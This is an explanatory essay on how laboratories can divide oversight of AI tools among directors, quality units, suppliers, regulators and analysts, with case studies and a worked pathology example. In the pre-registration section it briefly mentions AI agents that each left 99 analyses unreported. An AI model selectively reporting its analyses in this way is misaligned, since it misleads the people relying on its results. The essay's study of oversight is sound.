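The director decides how many results each analyst must review, what happens to someone who delays a report, and whether to buy the tool at all. EDPS describes an experiment that suggests these decisions matter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system corrected for bias and another did not, but the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests first, even when nobody had stated those interests. If staff do what they think the organisation wants, the person who sets its priorities should answer for the result.

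The weakness of giving oversight to a laboratory director is her distance from the work. One of Theranos's laboratory directors had visited his laboratory only twice. A director also has her own targets to meet, and in Queensland a manager apparently launched the extraction robot over her scientists' objections.

A separate quality unit isn't responsible for delivering this week's results, and it can compare every bench in the building. Osborne sees existing quality management as a good foundation, since forensic laboratories already validate methods, test competence, run audits and record corrective action. She would adapt these practices to problems that AI adds, such as model updates and human review that becomes less meaningful over time. But the unit's staff may know procedures better than chemistry. They can confirm that a validation report exists and is signed, but they could miss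 a misleading abstract.

A unit that works beside the same colleagues for years may also come to share their interests. EDPS summarises the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for institutionalised distrust, which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be wrong or biased. His principles include written justifications for each system, collective decisions, narrow mandates, and term limits or rotation. Rotation has a drawback in a laboratory, because a reviewer who moves on after two years leaves at about the time she has learned to recognise bad data.

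### The supplier

Only the supplier knows exactly what data the tool was trained on and what changed in the latest version. It also hears from every customer, so it can connect two odd results from laboratories that have had no contact with each other. STRmix's developers could warn all their users within a week of one user's report.

The supplier never sees the sample and profits when customers trust the tool. Green argues that vendors and the agencies that buy from them often promote an algorithm's abilities, then point to human review when it is criticised. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then told critics it was only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Responsibility for a bad result can then fall on the staff.

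A laboratory has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. Osborne recommends that buyers ask about validation, legal admissibility and what happens when the human disagrees with the system. They could also insist on notice of every update and the right to keep the old version until they have tested the new one.

### Regulators, journals and funders

EDPS recommends regular audits by outsiders, who don't share the laboratory's deadlines or its pride in the tool, and says these should examine the reviewers as well as the software. It cites an audit of VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, which found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The figure is hard to interpret because a perfect reviewer would also agree with the tool 95% of the time if the tool were right that often. An auditor needs to know which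 recommendations the officers rejected and whether they were right to reject them.

For research, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, argue that governments have promoted AI much faster than anyone has written rules for using it in laboratories. They blame the A-Lab episode partly on this gap and make three proposals:

- Teams running high-stakes AI discovery pipelines would register the model's architecture, the parameters of its training data and the validation plan in advance, as clinical trials do.
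- Journals and preprint servers would develop reviewers with the right skills and require a checklist. Authors would have to disclose the model's limitations and the biases in its training data, and give full access to the code.
- Funders could require applicants to explain how human oversight, explainability and continuing ethical review are part of the experimental workflow.

Pre-registration would have helped the A-Lab only if it had covered validation, because the network's architecture was not the main problem. A plan stating which measurements would count against a claimed compound, and who would search the older literature, might have stopped the claim of novelty. An AI agent's work is harder to pre-register because nobody knows its steps in advance. A team could instead register how many analyses the agent may run and promise to publish them all, which would have exposed the 99 models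 that each of Miao and colleagues' agents left out.

A journal checklist that requires open code is a weaker form of oversight. The code for AFNI, a brain-imaging package, was open, yet a mistake survived in it for 15 years, so open code may still go unread. Reviewers also have more to read. According to da Silva and colleagues, submissions to the chemistry preprint server ChemRxiv grew from about 1,200 to more than 9,600 between 2018 and 2024. Funders are better placed than journals because they act before the work begins, but they would be judging a description of oversight. They could instead ask for evidence, such as the share of planted errors that the applicant's reviewers caught on an earlier project.

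### The problem of many hands

Most laboratories will rely on several of these people at once. This creates what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a bad outcome but none of them may have done enough to deserve the blame. In Queensland, a manager launched the robot, someone wrote the abstract, later staff trusted it, and an outside expert gave the project too little weight, so nearly all of them could blame someone else.

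Sharing a task can also make people less careful. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their oversight template on an AI hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 45% of a tool's errors. Two who work independently should together catch

1 − 0.55² = 70%

But suppose the first relaxes because a colleague will look later, and catches 30%, while the second relaxes because a colleague has already looked, and catches 20%. Together they catch

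1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%

and the laboratory has paid for a second reviewer and gained nothing.

One remedy for carelessness is to have two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, which the EDPS describes as a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". This doesn't settle who is to blame for a mistake. The usual remedy for that is to name one accountable person, which has its own danger.

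### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so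 they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error for the accident. A presidential commission described systemic problems but wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She adds that plant managers had known about the troublesome pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, that workers had been told to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and that the control room's designers had left out information the operators needed.

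In a laboratory, the crumple zone is the analyst who takes the blame for a tool's errors because she signed for it, although other people set its threshold, its update schedule and her workload. Disciplining her does not change the threshold. According to the EDPS, an organisation should ask why its procedures let the error through before it asks why the person on duty failed to stop it.

But this argument can excuse too much. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. According to EDPS, the driver had a television show on her phone at the time. US investigators faulted both her distraction and Uber's failure to design a system that kept her attention. Both findings can be right. If analysts never answered for results they had approved without reading, they would have less reason to read them. Sterz and colleagues'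 conditions help because they make blame depend on the power and knowledge a person really had.

### Green's demand for evidence before adoption

Green would move the argument earlier, to when the institution decides whether to use the tool. He reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most research contradicts their assumption that people can provide this oversight. He thinks such policies are harmful because the promise of a human reviewer makes a doubtful tool look safe. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to introduce the system.

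Under his alternative, an agency must first show in writing that the tool suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the role people should play depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the tool has done in open, rigorous tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is reliable, the agency should rely mainly on the tool, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a great deal of discretion and the tool is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people keep the decision unless experiments show that the tool improves it.

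The agency must also test volunteers and then practitioners before launch to show that people can oversee the tool, and must keep monitoring practitioners afterwards. The public or an elected body then approves or rejects the plan.

A laboratory could do the testing in only about 33 hours if it planted 100 errors among 1,000 images and each image took two minutes to review. Most laboratory measurements need less discretion than a judge's sentencing decision, so Green's scheme would often favour using the tool and putting human effort into validation.

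One good objection is that planted errors test only the faults that someone thought of. Nobody planting wrong readings in Brisbane would have reproduced a robot that lost DNA. Another is that the old method keeps making mistakes while a laboratory waits for evidence. If hand counts are wrong 6% of the time and the new tool 2%, a laboratory that handles 30,000 images a year will make about 1,200 extra errors by waiting a year. Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately than officials, but he puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the new system. A fairer rule would require testing the old method on the same planted samples.

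### The regulator's view that everyone has a part

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* that senior leaders, data scientists and business owners all have to help make human review meaningful. Senior managers should approve the system's intended use and understand it well enough to challenge it. The people who test and approve the system are accountable if it undermines reviewers' ability to check it. Reviewers are accountable for accepting or rejecting each output, and must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. In *Governance and accountability in AI*, the ICO also asks for a designated lead to oversee AI systems.

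This advice is for organisations that use AI on personal data, and its strictest parts concern decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. It could matter to a hospital whose software chooses treatments, but not to a group counting cells in mice. It is also due for replacement. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the regulator published new draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026, after a 2025 change in the law.

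The ICO gives everyone a part in oversight, but the parts differ. If reviewers approve everything because they can't understand the output, the fault lies with whoever signed off the design. This division is the ICO's defence against the objection that sharing oversight can seem to recreate the problem of many hands, where so many people are involved that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

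The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports its conclusion that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it.

Green also disagrees with ICO about what to measure. ICO wants organisations to track how often reviewers accept the system's output, and may treat decisions as automated if reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they assessed the cases. Green objects to earlier guidance of this kind because people's overrides often make decisions worse. If an organisation expects to need many overrides, he says, it should improve the tool or stop using it. The requirement to show an assessment answers part of his objection, since a careful reviewer of a very good tool could agree with it nearly every time and still have notes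 showing how she assessed each case.

### Overseeing results and overseeing the system

Some of these disagreements come from treating oversight as a single job. Gaube and colleagues separate it into layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and may lead someone to retrain the model or redesign the work. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

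In one radiology example, a radiologist notices a wrong output and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of false alarms and missed cases. A governance committee restricts the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. People in each layer of oversight can alert those in the others, and one person can work in more than one layer.

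This arrangement largely resolves the choice between the practitioner and the quality unit, because they look for different errors and a laboratory needs both. It doesn't settle whether to adopt the tool, which Green thinks matters most, or whose decision prevails. If the clinical lead wants to suspend the software and the committee wants to keep it, the example gives no rule for deciding between them. In a laboratory of four people, the same scientist might fill every role and so oversee herself. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can become symbolic and that overseers can become scapegoats, and they call for better ways of measuring whether oversight works.

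### What surveys have asked

Da Silva and colleagues collect surveys of scientists from 2023 to 2025. Wiley found that the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% to 62% between 2024 and 2025, while the share worried about invented answers rose from 51% to 64%. In Elsevier's 2025 survey of 3,000 researchers, 58% used AI in their research and 27% felt adequately trained. In another 2025 survey of 232 US academic scientists, 65% had used generative AI for teaching or research, and many wanted their institutions to provide safeguards.

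None of the findings they list shows who validates a tool in these researchers' laboratories, or who is allowed to stop it. The training figure suggests that oversight by the practitioner alone would often fail, since most researchers don't feel prepared for it. Osborne's work in forensic science may get closer to the question. In May 2026 she was interviewing and surveying people in the field on topics including how AI tools are changing accountability.

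### A laboratory buys an image-analysis tool

Suppose a pathology laboratory buys software that counts dividing cells in images of tumour tissue, which helps doctors judge how fast a tumour is growing. Twenty analysts each handle 30 images a week. The software gets 2% of the counts badly wrong, and the analysts catch 45% of those, about the rate of the best radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The laboratory could make either the analysts or a quality unit mainly responsible for oversight.

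| Duty | Bench arrangement | Central arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The specialist who chose the software | The quality unit |
| Approval of updates | The specialist | The quality unit |
| Review of results | The analyst who prepared the slide | The same analyst, who logs every correction |
| Stop authority | Each analyst for her own slides, the specialist for all | The head of the quality unit |
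| Incident reporting | The specialist tells the supplier | The quality unit tells the supplier, the director and the doctors affected |

Now suppose the supplier sends an update that raises the error rate to 6%. Under the bench arrangement, the specialist tries it on a few slides, sees nothing wrong and approves it. Each analyst used to correct

30 × 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.27

counts a week, or about one a month. After the update she corrects 0.81 a week. If she became suspicious whenever she corrected two or more in a week, she would be suspicious in only about one week in five. The quality unit, adding up the corrections of all twenty analysts, would see them rise from about 5 a week to about 16. If errors occur independently, an alarm set at 12 would go off by mistake in about one week in a hundred and would catch the bad update within its first week 88% of the time.

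The central arrangement does worse when a problem is local. Suppose one analyst's staining machine starts to stain too darkly, and the software gets 30% of her counts wrong. She will probably notice, because she now corrects about four counts a week instead of one a month. But the laboratory's weekly total of corrections rises only to about 9, which would trigger the alarm in about one week in five. She can't stop the software, and the central unit, which can, would usually see nothing unusual. Under the bench arrangement, she would stop using it the afternoon she noticed.

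The unit could fix this by adding an alarm that goes off when any analyst makes three corrections in a week. That would catch the staining fault within a week 77% of the time, and across all twenty analysts it would go off by mistake about once in 19 weeks. It works only if analysts log every correction, and a busy analyst might type in the right number without logging it.

Each arrangement also gives the authority to stop the software to people with a bias. The specialist chose the software and may be slow to withdraw it. The quality unit may withdraw it too readily, because it does none of the extra work that follows. If a hand count takes ten minutes, stopping the software adds 100 hours of work a week, and patients wait longer for their results. A director who has to find staff for those hours may start to overrule the unit.

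Incident reporting could fail in either place. The specialist might call the supplier, get a fix and never tell the doctors who received wrong counts. The quality unit would tell them, but analysts may report fewer incidents if every report starts a formal investigation.

Neither arrangement would detect software that undercounts every image by 10%, because the analysts would make no more corrections than before. The laboratory would need slides with known counts, and someone to run them after every update. The specialist is the best person to choose the slides, since she knows which tumours stain faintly, and the quality unit is better suited to keeping them and running the test. A laboratory of four people has no separate quality unit, but it could swap slides with another laboratory, so that each one's specialist tests the other's software.
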